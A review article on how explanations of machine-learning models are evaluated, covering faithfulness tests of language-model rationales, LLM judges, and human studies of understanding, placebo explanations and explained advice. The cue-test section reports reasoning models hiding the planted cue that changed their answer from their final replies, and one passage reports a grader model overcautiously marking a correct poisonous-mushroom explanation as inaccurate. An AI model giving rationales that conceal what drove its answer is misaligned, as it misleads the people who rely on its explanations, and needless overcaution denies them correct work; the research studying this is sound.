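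*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* measures simulatability instead, with a language model as the reader. The models under test answered questions about Wikipedia passages. For each of 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passage, a perturbation method found the part of the passage that most influenced the answer to one question, and a template turned this finding into a written explanation. GPT-5 mini then predicted the tested model's answer to the other question, once with the explanation and once without. Naming the most influential sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. Naming the most influential word changed the share by about one point at most, and lowered it for two of the three models.

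The same attribution method can therefore look useful or worthless depending on the unit of text it scores. A gain is also weak evidence that the attribution was correct, since the second question may have little to do with the sentence that determined the answer to the first question. In another test, the researchers trained a small model to imitate the original with the explanations as extra material, and the attributions gave no consistent gain.

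### Does the prose match the attribution?

Zytek and colleagues checked their Grader against human labels before relying on it. They paired 50 SHAP explanations with texts, and 16 of the texts contained a deliberate error in a value or in the direction of an effect. The Grader's accuracy rating matched the human label in 48 of the 50 cases. But the researchers had adjusted its instructions on these same texts until agreement reached at least 95%, so the result probably overstates how well it would perform on new texts.

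The Grader did have trouble with new texts. For one mushroom, the lack of odour and the broad gills both raised the predicted risk of poison. The text reported this correctly, but the Grader marked it as inaccurate. Zytek and colleagues speculate that safety training had made GPT-4o overcautious about anything to do with poisonous mushrooms. It may also have relied on common sense rather than the numbers, as the weaker narrators did with the credit model of Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens. A plain program, like the one in He and Martens's revision loop, is less likely to make this kind of error.

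A text can also lose what was useful in the attribution without stating anything false, for example through vague paraphrase, and a check for false statements would miss this. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, GPT-4o mini rewrote the selected evidence as one fluent sentence, with an instruction to add nothing. This increased correct predictions by only about 2 points, compared with 10 to 17 for the template that quoted the influential sentence word for word.

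### Does a rationale mention the cue that changed the answer?

When a language model explains itself, nobody has a correct explanation to compare with. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) adds that many of these models are so large, and so often proprietary, that methods which trace an output through the network are nearly impossible to apply. Researchers therefore plant a cause of their own. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The procedure has four steps:

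1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the answer in the cue.
4. Check whether the working acknowledges the cue.

Across 498 questions, five kinds of written cue led models to switch their answers 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found an acknowledgement of the cue in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference.

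Young also scored the same cases by searching for keywords and passing any text without a match to a panel of three language models. The two methods often disagree:

| Cue | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
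| The answer an automatic grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer from unauthorised access to the key | 88.4% | 79.4% |

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports, from the same data, that the choice of method makes the most difference for the professor and the supposed earlier answer. Of all the cues, models acknowledged the professor most often by the keyword method, but second least often by Sonnet's judgement. The keyword search counted any mention of a professor, whereas Sonnet had to decide whether the argument depended on the cue. Working that mentions the professor's view and then builds a separate case for C passes the keyword search but could well fail Sonnet's test.

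Rates from different studies are hard to compare for the same reason. Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such cues 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and suggests that the difference comes from blunter cues, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

People who receive a written reason usually see only the final reply. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the cue in about 87.5% of their written reasoning but in 28.6% of their final replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression. Part of it may instead be due to the prompt, which told the models to select one answer, because a reply of little more than a letter cannot mention the cue.

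Researchers also disagree about what a missing cue proves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a rationale can be faithful without mentioning the cue. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes several ways a cue could work, such as pushing the model into an argument it would otherwise recognise as flawed, or slightly biasing many steps without being mentioned. If the bias is gradual, each written step may be a real step towards the answer, and the text leaves out only why the steps favoured one direction. That is still a serious omission for the person affected by the decision. If an applicant's postcode biased a lending decision in this way, the explanation would omit the fact the applicant most needs.

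A switch to C after the professor's remark may also be due to chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations for the same input on different runs. Young used the setting that minimises randomness but ran each version of a question only once, so some of the 10,276 switches may have had nothing to do with the cue.

### Does a rationale predict answers to altered inputs?

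Cue tests cover only the causes that a researcher thought to plant. A broader test measures whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do with a slightly different case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues ran this test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). The tasks were like those given to an ordinary classifier, such as judging from a short profile whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will leave. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. The researchers then found another case in the same dataset that differed in one or two facts, and five language models predicted the original model's answer to the new case, with and without seeing the explanation.

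Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the score is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, which means 4 to 11 more correct predictions in every 100. The explanations therefore contained information about the models, but they produced less than half of the possible improvement.

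Some explanations did harm, with 5% to 15% of them, depending on the model, leaving all five predictors with the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which would have killed the four men.

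How much a model's reasons help also depends on whether it writes them before or after its answer. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, reasons written after the answer raised correct predictions by 3 to 4 points, while step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised them by 18 to 24. This fits the point that a reason can influence an answer only if it comes first. But much of the larger gain came from information about the passage. Llama 3's reasoning raised correct predictions about Llama 3 by 24 points, but it also raised those about the two other models by an average of 18. In the paper's example of a success, the reasoning includes the statement that the passage does not mention the office the second question asks about, which makes the answer almost obvious.

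The size of the benefit also depends on the set-up, so a good score on one task does not reliably predict a good score on another. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness varied with the model and the dataset. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that the gain varied with how researchers altered the inputs and who made the prediction.

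In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for causes of model behaviour that nobody had planted. A language model searched other models' replies, mostly to real users' prompts, for odd behaviour. It then edited the prompt and compared 30 responses to each version, which helps avoid mistaking chance for an effect. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

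The researchers then used such findings to train models to explain their own behaviour. The resulting explanations helped weak language models predict the effect of an edit, but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Strong models can already predict a good deal from the conversation alone, so wrong explanations can turn more of their correct predictions into errors.

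The two studies differ on whether a model can explain or predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Mayne and colleagues found a model's own explanations more informative than those of other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on records of their own and each other's behaviour, and found that each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The results could both hold, since the first study compared explanations from models as released and the second compared predictions after special training.

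### Language models as judges of quality

Many studies also use language models to rate how good a text is, which is more subjective than predicting an answer that is either right or wrong. In a common method called G-Eval, the model receives a criterion such as coherence, writes out steps for assessing it, and applies them to the text. The score is an average of the possible marks, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model gives probabilities of 0.1 to a mark of 3, 0.6 to 4 and 0.3 to 5, the score is 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2.

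Judges of this kind tend to favour longer texts and texts from their own model family, and when they rank several texts, the order of presentation can affect the ranking. *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a moderate rank correlation of 0.51 between G-Eval's scores and human ratings. Agreement may differ for other kinds of text, including the recommender explanations in a later section.

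Lukassen and colleagues used G-Eval to find out what makes a narrated attribution score well. The texts explained forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use. The study used four forecasting models, three attribution conditions (SHAP, LIME or none), three language models as writers and eight ways of prompting them, in every combination except a few that made no sense. This produced 660 texts about three weeks. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 rated each text for accuracy, relevance to lay readers, relevance to experts and helpfulness.

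| What varied | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Attribution | SHAP 4.28, LIME 4.28, none 4.24 |
| Writer | DeepSeek-R1 4.66, GPT-4o 4.29, Llama 3 8B 3.90 |
| Forecasting model | XGBoost 4.38, random forest 4.23, neural network 4.19 |
| Prompt | merging several drafts 4.44, plain instruction 4.35, lowest-scoring prompts 4.01 |

The choice of language model to write the explanations made the most difference to the scores. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the two judges, which may have added to its lead, although averaging the two judges' scores limits the effect. Merging several drafts scored 0.09 points higher than a plain instruction but used seven times as many tokens. The fourth forecasting model, SARIMAX, is a classical statistical model whose coefficients an expert can read directly. Explanations of its forecasts still scored lowest, at 4.10 against 4.39 for XGBoost when neither came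 with an attribution.

Attributions made little difference to the scores. Texts written without one scored 4.49 for accuracy, against 4.53 with SHAP and 4.57 with LIME. Only the rating for relevance to experts clearly improved with an attribution, and the gain was small. Without an attribution, a writer has no information about which inputs moved the forecast and has to guess from the input values and general knowledge about heating and holidays. The judges scored these guesses almost as high, so a high score is no evidence that a text reports how the model produced the forecast.

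### From quality scores to usefulness

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, tested whether high-scoring texts help readers with tasks. The study kept the French household, XGBoost, SHAP and the plain instruction. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a text of at most 200 words for each of 60 weekly forecasts. The same two models then served as the readers and were told to act as someone with a limited background in statistics. They made 2,730 judgments across five tasks and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5.

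One of GPT-4o's texts explains a forecast of 175 kWh. It correctly reports that the time of year raised the forecast by 24.0 and that consumption in two earlier weeks lowered it by 13.5 and 11.8. It then says the reader can reasonably trust the prediction, give or take 25 kWh. The household used 208 kWh, 33 more than the forecast.

In the comparisons below, the readers had the input values and the SHAP values whether or not they had a text:

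| Task | Correct without text | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how large the forecast's error is, in four bands | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Same task, with some readers given another week's text | 45.0% | 47.9% (45.8% with the other week's text) |
| Predict whether the forecast rises, falls or stays similar after three inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge the error of a new forecast after studying five others, with or without texts | 36.4% | 40.5% |
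| Decide whether a forecast is reliable: normal inputs | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Decide whether a forecast is reliable: corrupted inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the improvements is statistically significant, but the drop in the last row is. Lukassen and colleagues call the contrast between high ratings and lack of benefit the Quality-Usefulness Gap.

#### Confidence

A text from another week serves as a placebo explanation because it looks right but describes a different forecast. Average confidence was 3.81 without a text, 3.95 with the right text and 3.90 with the wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that having a text raised confidence, whatever its content. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the rise with the wrong text falls just short of statistical significance. On the first task, adding the right text to the same data did not raise confidence significantly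 either.

The two language models also differed in ways the averages don't show. DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose from 3.62 without a text to 3.90 with the right text, but only to 3.71 with the wrong one, so it may have responded partly to the content. GPT-4o's confidence was 4.00 both without a text and with the right one, and 4.09 with the wrong one.

#### Corrupted inputs

For the reliability task, the researchers replaced the household's consumption over the previous seven weeks with unseasonal values, far too low in cold months and far too high in warm ones. They reran XGBoost and SHAP on these inputs and had the language models write new texts. The texts described the new attributions as if nothing were wrong, and the share of bad forecasts that the readers caught fell by half.

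DeepSeek-R1 made nearly all the correct detections. It flagged 55.0% of the corrupted cases without a text and 29.2% with one. GPT-4o flagged only 5.0% without a text and 0.8% with one, so its rate had little room to fall. With a text, DeepSeek-R1 also raised fewer false alarms about normal forecasts, 3.3% instead of 10.0%. The text made it more likely to call any forecast reliable, much as the explanation in the invented example made the doctors follow more advice, both correct and incorrect. The drop in flagged corrupted cases is the study's strongest result, and these are the cases where a reader most needs a warning.

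#### How much the missing benefits prove

The failure to find gains is less conclusive. On the task with altered inputs, the odds of a correct answer were 1.37 times as high with the text, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.79 to 2.37, so the text could have lowered the odds or doubled them. For learning from five examples, the interval ran from 0.75 to 4.61. Lukassen and colleagues also set a range of effects too small to matter, and none of their results met their standard for showing that the true effect lies within it.

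The tasks about the size of the error are a doubtful test of an explanation. In 29 of the 60 weeks the error fell in the second band, from 5% to 15%, so a reader who always chose that band would have been right 48% of the time, more often than the language models were in any condition. SHAP values explain why a forecast is high or low, but they may contain little information about how wrong it is. In the first task, 95 of the 720 replies were also unreadable and counted as wrong. Excluding those replies, the language models were right 46.7% of the time without the text and 46.5% with it. Predicting the effect of altered inputs is a fairer test of whether a text explains the model, but the gain of 4.6 points on that task is too uncertain to accept or dismiss.

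A more basic limit is the choice of readers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 can read a table of nine SHAP values, and the text mostly repeated that table. The prose is needed by people who cannot read such a table. Lukassen and colleagues did not test the text alone, because the text would have included the numbers that this condition was meant to withhold. Their design therefore measures what the text adds to the numbers but leaves open whether the text could replace them. The survey by Martens and colleagues suggests that it could for some people, since lay readers predicted the effect of changed inputs better from a story than from a SHAP plot.

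The study also covered only one household, one forecasting model and one attribution method, and it explained forecasts of a quantity rather than a classifier's choice of category. The corrupted values were all extreme and of one kind. Both language models are old by the standards of late 2026, and a newer one might flag a January with almost no heating.

Lukassen and colleagues expect the gap to be larger for people, because fluent writing may sway them more easily, but only studies with people can test this. Such studies can test whether a written explanation helps someone who cannot interpret an attribution understand the model better, and whether an irrelevant text raises a person's confidence, as placebo experiments do. They can also show whether people read the whole text and how they use knowledge that is missing from the data. For example, a householder who remembers last January's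 heating bill might reject a reassuring text that both language models accepted.

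## Experiments on whether readers understand the model

Most experiments with people measure simulatability. Participants study a model's outputs, with or without explanations, and then predict what the model will do in other cases. Many of these experiments explain the model with numbers, charts or highlighted images rather than sentences. Their results are still relevant to written explanations, because systems write those from the same material.

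### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

Suppose participants read "The filter gave this message a spam probability of 0.92, mainly because of the word 'prize'" and must then predict whether the filter will call the same message spam. Everyone will be right, because the sentence contains the answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, note that three earlier studies had used the same cases for explaining and for testing. They kept the two apart, in a test with four stages:

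1. Participants study 16 cases with the correct labels and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases.
3. They return to the 16 study cases, which now come with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the same new cases again.

The score is the improvement between the two rounds of predictions. In the forward test, the new cases never come with explanations, so participants have to apply what they learned from earlier cases. In the counterfactual test, participants see a case, the model's output and an altered copy of the case. They predict the model's output for the copy, first without and then with an explanation of the original output.

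Common sense could also inflate the scores. A person who can tell a positive film review from a negative one can usually predict an accurate classifier's output without knowing how it works. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of right and wrong outputs so that guessing the true label would not help. They also made participants answer every question, because otherwise a method that explains only a few easy cases could look better than it is.

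The design has two weaknesses. Participants could not look back at the study cases while predicting, and some said they had trouble remembering what they learned. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) alternates study and test cases to reduce this problem. Participants also saw the study cases twice, and no group saw them a second time without explanations, so part of any gain could come from practice.

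### Five methods, few gains

Hase and Bansal tested 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 predictions from them. One neural network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

The students saw one of five kinds of explanation, including LIME. Anchor gave a rule, such as a word whose presence makes the output very likely. The prototype method showed the most similar known example, and the decision boundary method showed a series of edits that ended in a different output. The composite combined all four. Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did".

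| Method | Reviews: change in correct predictions | Reviews: rating | Records: change in correct predictions | Records: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 points | 4.78 | +11.3 points | 5.36 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | 3.86 | +5.0 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | 4.45 | +1.7 | 4.20 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 3.85 | +5.3 | 4.61 |
| Composite | +3.8 | 4.47 | +0.3 | 5.10 |

Before the explanations, students were right about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on records. The only statistically significant change in the table is LIME's gain on records, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 20 points. When Hase and Bansal combined the two datasets and analyzed the two tests separately, the prototype method added a significant 9.5 points on the counterfactual test but nothing on the forward test. Two of the 20 comparisons were therefore significant, while chance alone would produce about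 one. With so few students, the experiment could also have missed real but modest benefits.

One case suggests why a correct explanation may not help. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's whole explanation was the word "bittersweet". When "teary" replaced that word and other words changed too, the network's rating became negative. Only 7 of 13 students answered correctly after reading explanations of this case. Anchor's rule covers only sentences that contain "bittersweet", so students could not use it to predict the rating of a sentence without that word. Such a rule gives a sufficient condition for the output, but readers needed to know which words were necessary.

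The ratings predicted these results poorly. On records, students rated the composite second best, yet it barely improved their accuracy. On reviews, Hase and Bansal compared ratings with individual answers and found no link, though they could not exclude a small one. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) later used Hase and Bansal's forward-test results to check algorithms that stand in for human readers.

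### Where explanations did raise understanding

People can learn to predict a model if it is simple enough to show in full. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model, which multiplies each fact about an apartment by a fixed number and adds up the results. One version used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, and another used eight facts. Some participants saw the formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the predicted price. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, those given a model had to guess each prediction before they saw it.

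People guessed most accurately when they saw the formula with two facts and least accurately when they saw it with eight, doing worse than people who saw no formula. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices produced the same pattern.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, object that predicting a linear model's output takes only simple multiplication, which is far from understanding a modern network. This limits what we can conclude about complex models from the result, but it doesn't make the result trivial, since the people with the longer formula could have done the multiplication too.

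Seeing the formula also did not help people notice a bad prediction. When the model greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the formula corrected the price less than people who did not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted those who saw the formula. In the fourth experiment, some participants also read a note that such an apartment was unusual, and among them the difference between people who saw the formula and people who did not almost disappeared.

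Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, found larger gains when people could experiment with the model. Their 199 participants studied an algorithm that sorted applicants to a master's programme into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept. Two of the four explanation screens were interactive, so users could change an applicant's details and see the resulting decision. One interactive screen and one static screen also had a bar chart showing how the details added up to the result. A comparison group saw only a list of the details the algorithm considered.

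Everyone then answered 12 questions, such as which of two higher test scores would improve an applicant's chances more. Cheng and colleagues hid the names of the details in some questions so that people couldn't answer from common knowledge, such as that better grades help. The comparison group averaged 4.6 correct answers. The table shows how the other groups differed from it.

| Screen | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | Minutes spent |
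|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive, with chart | +2.87 | +0.69 | +7.1 |
| Interactive, no chart | +2.31 | +0.64 | +5.2 |
| Static, with chart | +1.34 | +0.30 | +2.7 |
| Static, no chart | +0.55 | +0.28 | +1.1 |

Cheng and colleagues write that all four screens raised quiz scores, but their figures do not support this for the static screen without a chart, whose gain could be due to chance. The static screen with a chart did raise scores, yet its users did not feel they understood significantly more. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart made people aware of how complicated the algorithm was.

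The interactive screens took more time to use, and some of their advantage may have come from participants looking up answers. Cheng and colleagues say participants used the screens to answer the quiz. Anyone who could enter the details of an applicant from the quiz would have seen the model's decision. Hase and Bansal designed their test to avoid this problem.

Gains were smaller for a network that recognises objects in photographs. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 people to predict whether it would detect a cat or a horse in 14 images, and paid them a bonus for each correct answer. For each image, everyone saw 12 similar images with the network's results. Half also saw heat maps of the areas that had influenced those results. The maps raised correct predictions from 55.1% to 60.7%, while random guessing would give 50%. The maps drew attention to particular features, such as the rails under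 a train in one of the paper's examples, but knowing a few such features was not enough to predict the network's results.

### Learning from written explanations

Written explanations can teach people to predict a system's output. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested this in *Beyond Satisfaction* with an online calculator for Social Security, the American state pension. Americans can start their pension at any age from 62 to 70, and waiting longer brings a larger monthly payment. The calculator uses facts such as income, marriage and lifespan to work out which ages bring in the most money. Choosing the best age in this experiment therefore meant predicting the calculator's output.

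The 189 participants first practised on ten made-up people or couples and saw the correct ages after each answer. One group saw nothing else. A second group also read a text that looked like an explanation but added no information, and a third read what Shymanski and colleagues call an actionable explanation, which told them something new about how the calculator works. All three groups then answered ten new cases without any help.

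Readers of the actionable texts came significantly closer to the right ages than readers of the empty ones. Compared with the group that had no text, they earned significantly more bonus money, but their average error in years was not significantly smaller. The two measures differ because an answer four or more years out earned no bonus, however large the error. The type of text accounted for only about 6% of the variation in error. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people who learned chess puzzles with actionable explanations also did better on a later test than people who had read empty ones.

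The researchers wrote these texts by hand to match the calculator, and participants could use the information in later cases. Both were advantages over most automatic texts. A loan refusal letter that lists two missed payments may be accurate and still give the reader little idea of how the bank would judge someone else.

Text from a language model did less well in *Do Language Models Help or Harm?* (Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues, 2026). Participants identified dog breeds with the help of an image classifier and a heat map, and in some cases a narrative written by GPT-4o. The narratives raised people's confidence but not their accuracy, and made them more likely to accept the classifier's mistakes. Participants did not have to predict the classifier's answers, so the experiment does not show whether the narratives helped them understand it better.

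### Filling in what the explanation leaves out

Readers can also draw false conclusions from a true explanation. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 British adults on explanations of models that predict the risk of disease. They chose models simple enough for every explanation to be exactly right, so any mistake came from how participants read the explanations.

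Participants saw four explanations and judged two statements about each as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". Each explanation gave enough information to tell whether one of the statements was true, but not the other. For instance, one explanation was a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall. One statement about it was that raising someone's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The right answer was "cannot infer", because the chart showed how much these measurements mattered but not whether they raised or lowered the predicted risk.

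When the explanation gave enough information to judge the statement, 85% of people answered correctly with a chart of how the output changed as two measurements varied, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with a written counterfactual, and 50% with the model itself, shown as an equation or a decision tree. When the explanation did not give enough information, 39% recognised this with the counterfactual, the highest share for any format, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. The two charts that people found easiest to read did significantly worse than the counterfactual.

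People who drew an unsupported conclusion from the bar chart were also more confident than people who saw that they could not draw one. Xuan and colleagues conclude that an explanation can mislead more when it is easy to follow. Their test may exaggerate the problem a little, because most people know that a high body mass index is unhealthy, and some may have answered from that knowledge rather than from the chart. But loan applicants will also use what they already know when they read a decision letter. An applicant who reads that debt was the most important factor may well assume that paying it off would have reversed the decision.

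Counterfactuals avoid that gap, but readers seem to find them harder to understand. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people decide on eight loan requests with different kinds of help. Participants rated counterfactual explanations as less understandable, though they made more accurate decisions overall with them. These ratings measure how clear the explanations felt, whereas the 53% in the disease study comes from a comprehension test. Both results point to some difficulty in understanding counterfactuals, but Cau and Spano's also shows that people can use an explanation well without finding it clear.

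### How firm is the feeling of understanding?

Psychologists have found that people overrate how well they understand everyday things such as bicycles, and lower their rating once they have to explain how those things work. This overrating is called the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for it in people who read SHAP explanations.

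Participants acted as private lenders. They saw a table of 16 loan requests with a model's predicted default risk for each. Colours showed which facts had raised or lowered the risk, and participants could load more requests or make up their own. They then wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked and took a test of eight predictions. Forty people did this with a moderator on a video call, and 107 did it online alone. At each stage, all participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

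| When they gave the rating | With a moderator | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After using the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After explaining the model themselves | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The instructions defined a rating of 4 as understanding the relative importance of the facts. People working alone rated themselves above 4 on average before seeing any explanation, and the explanations raised their ratings further. On the test, they got an average of 2.66 of the eight questions right and the moderated group got 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The participants learned something about the model, but less than their ratings implied.

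Writing an explanation significantly lowered people's ratings of their own understanding only in the moderated study, where 48% of people lowered their rating, compared with 25% of those working alone. People with a moderator spent about 11 minutes on the writing and the others about 7, so the task may lower confidence only if people take it seriously. The prediction test did not lower ratings in either group. The large drop among people working alone came when they saw their results, and a poor score would lower most people's opinion of their own understanding. Chromik and colleagues therefore have good evidence that the first ratings were too high, but weaker evidence that explaining the model is enough to correct them.

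### Placebo explanations

If people feel they understand more than they do, an explanation without content might produce the same feeling. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiment behind this idea, published by Ellen Langer and colleagues in 1978. A researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copier. When the request was to copy five pages, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason and 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed to "May I use the xerox machine, because I have to make copies?", which adds no information. Langer's group concluded that people pay attention to the content of a reason only when something prompts them to, such as a larger request.

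Eiband and colleagues applied the idea to an app that recommended meals for losing weight. They divided 30 people into three groups of ten. One group saw no explanations. The placebo group read sentences such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The third group read that the algorithm used the details to work out calorie and nutritional needs, and also saw how certain the app was.

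| Agreed or strongly agreed | No explanation | Placebo | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Felt they had understood how the app processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The placebo readers had learned nothing about the algorithm, yet most felt that they understood it, even though all 30 participants in the experiment had a background in IT. The groups are too small to show that placebo and informative texts work equally well. Six people strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm after reading the informative texts, compared with three after the placebo, and this difference might persist in a larger sample. The informative texts were also fictional, because the app was a mock-up with no working algorithm.

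Shymanski and colleagues review several later studies, whose results vary. In one, placebo explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. In another, they increased trust only when readers believed that a person had given the explanation. In a third, they made human moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators. Placebo explanations may therefore influence people who know they are dealing with a machine, but not reliably.

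Shymanski and colleagues' own experiment is the most useful here because it measured learning as well as opinion. Readers of the empty pension texts did no better on the test than people who had read nothing, but they were about as satisfied as readers of the actionable texts, who learned more. With 63 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small difference in satisfaction. Each person also saw only one kind of text, so readers of the empty texts, like almost anyone who receives a reason for a decision, had nothing better to compare them with.

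Satisfaction ratings can show that readers want an explanation, or find one too long or confusing, but not whether they learned anything from it. Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing explanations with a placebo as well as with no explanation, because only the placebo comparison isolates the effect of the content.

### Text or charts, novices or experts

To compare text with charts fairly, a study has to give both the same content, and few studies do. In the disease study, the written counterfactual scored below the two charts, but it also contained different information, so the wording may not explain the result. The survey by Martens and colleagues comes closer because its stories and plots drew on the same SHAP values. Readers predicted the effect of changed inputs better from the stories. Chromik observes in *Making SHAP Rap* that even machine-learning experts have trouble reading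 such plots correctly, and argues for combining charts with text. In Naiseh and colleagues' dog-breed experiment, however, the added text made people more confident but not more accurate.

Evidence on expertise is just as thin, partly because the word covers two things, one of which is technical knowledge. Cheng and colleagues found that participants with a degree answered about one more question correctly, but found no sign that education or technical literacy changed how much the explanations helped. Their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference. The benefit of an interactive screen over a static one was 0.9 questions smaller for people with degrees, with a standard error of 0.68.

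The other is knowledge of the subject. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, varied this by showing the same 96 English speakers handwritten digits in familiar Arabic numerals and in the script of Kannada, an Indian language. A network had classified each digit, and the explanation was the three most similar digits from its training data. Participants judged whether the network was right. They took longer with the Kannada digits and had more trouble telling the network's correct answers from its mistakes, although they had the same kind of explanation.

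To use such an explanation, a reader has to know which differences between two shapes matter, and novices lack that knowledge. Everyone in the experiment saw explanations, so the results don't show how much the explanations helped either group. Ford and Keane also cite an earlier study of the familiar digits, in which people who saw explanations still recognised the network's mistakes but judged them less wrong than people who saw none did.

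## Experiments on decisions made with explained advice

A person can learn something about a model and still not make better decisions with its advice. To test whether a reason improves decisions, an experimenter gives one group advice with a reason and another group the same advice without one. If the second group got no advice, the experimenter couldn't tell whether any improvement came from the reason or from the advice itself. The experimenter should also score decisions made with right advice separately from those made with wrong advice, as in the invented example of the doctors.

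### Explained advice against advice alone

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues made this comparison with more than 1,500 online workers. Earlier studies had reported that explanations help. But the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people agree with it more would have raised their accuracy. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the classifier and unaided people did about equally well.

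Some participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. Everyone who received advice also saw how confident the classifier was. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words. For the exam, the researchers found no automatic method that produced reasonable explanations, so they condensed the arguments in a preparation book to one or two sentences. The book had arguments only for the correct answers, so they wrote equally fluent ones for the wrong answers.

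On the beer reviews, the classifier was right 84% of the time and unaided people were right 82% of the time. People who saw the classifier's advice and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words were right 88% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. For the beer reviews and the exam, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the advice was right and lowered it when the advice was wrong, and the two changes nearly cancelled out.

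The book reviews were an exception. When the classifier was wrong about a book review, people who saw explanations did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot the classifier's mistakes on these reviews without help, and participants found out after each answer whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people who saw the classifier make obvious mistakes learned to rely on it less.

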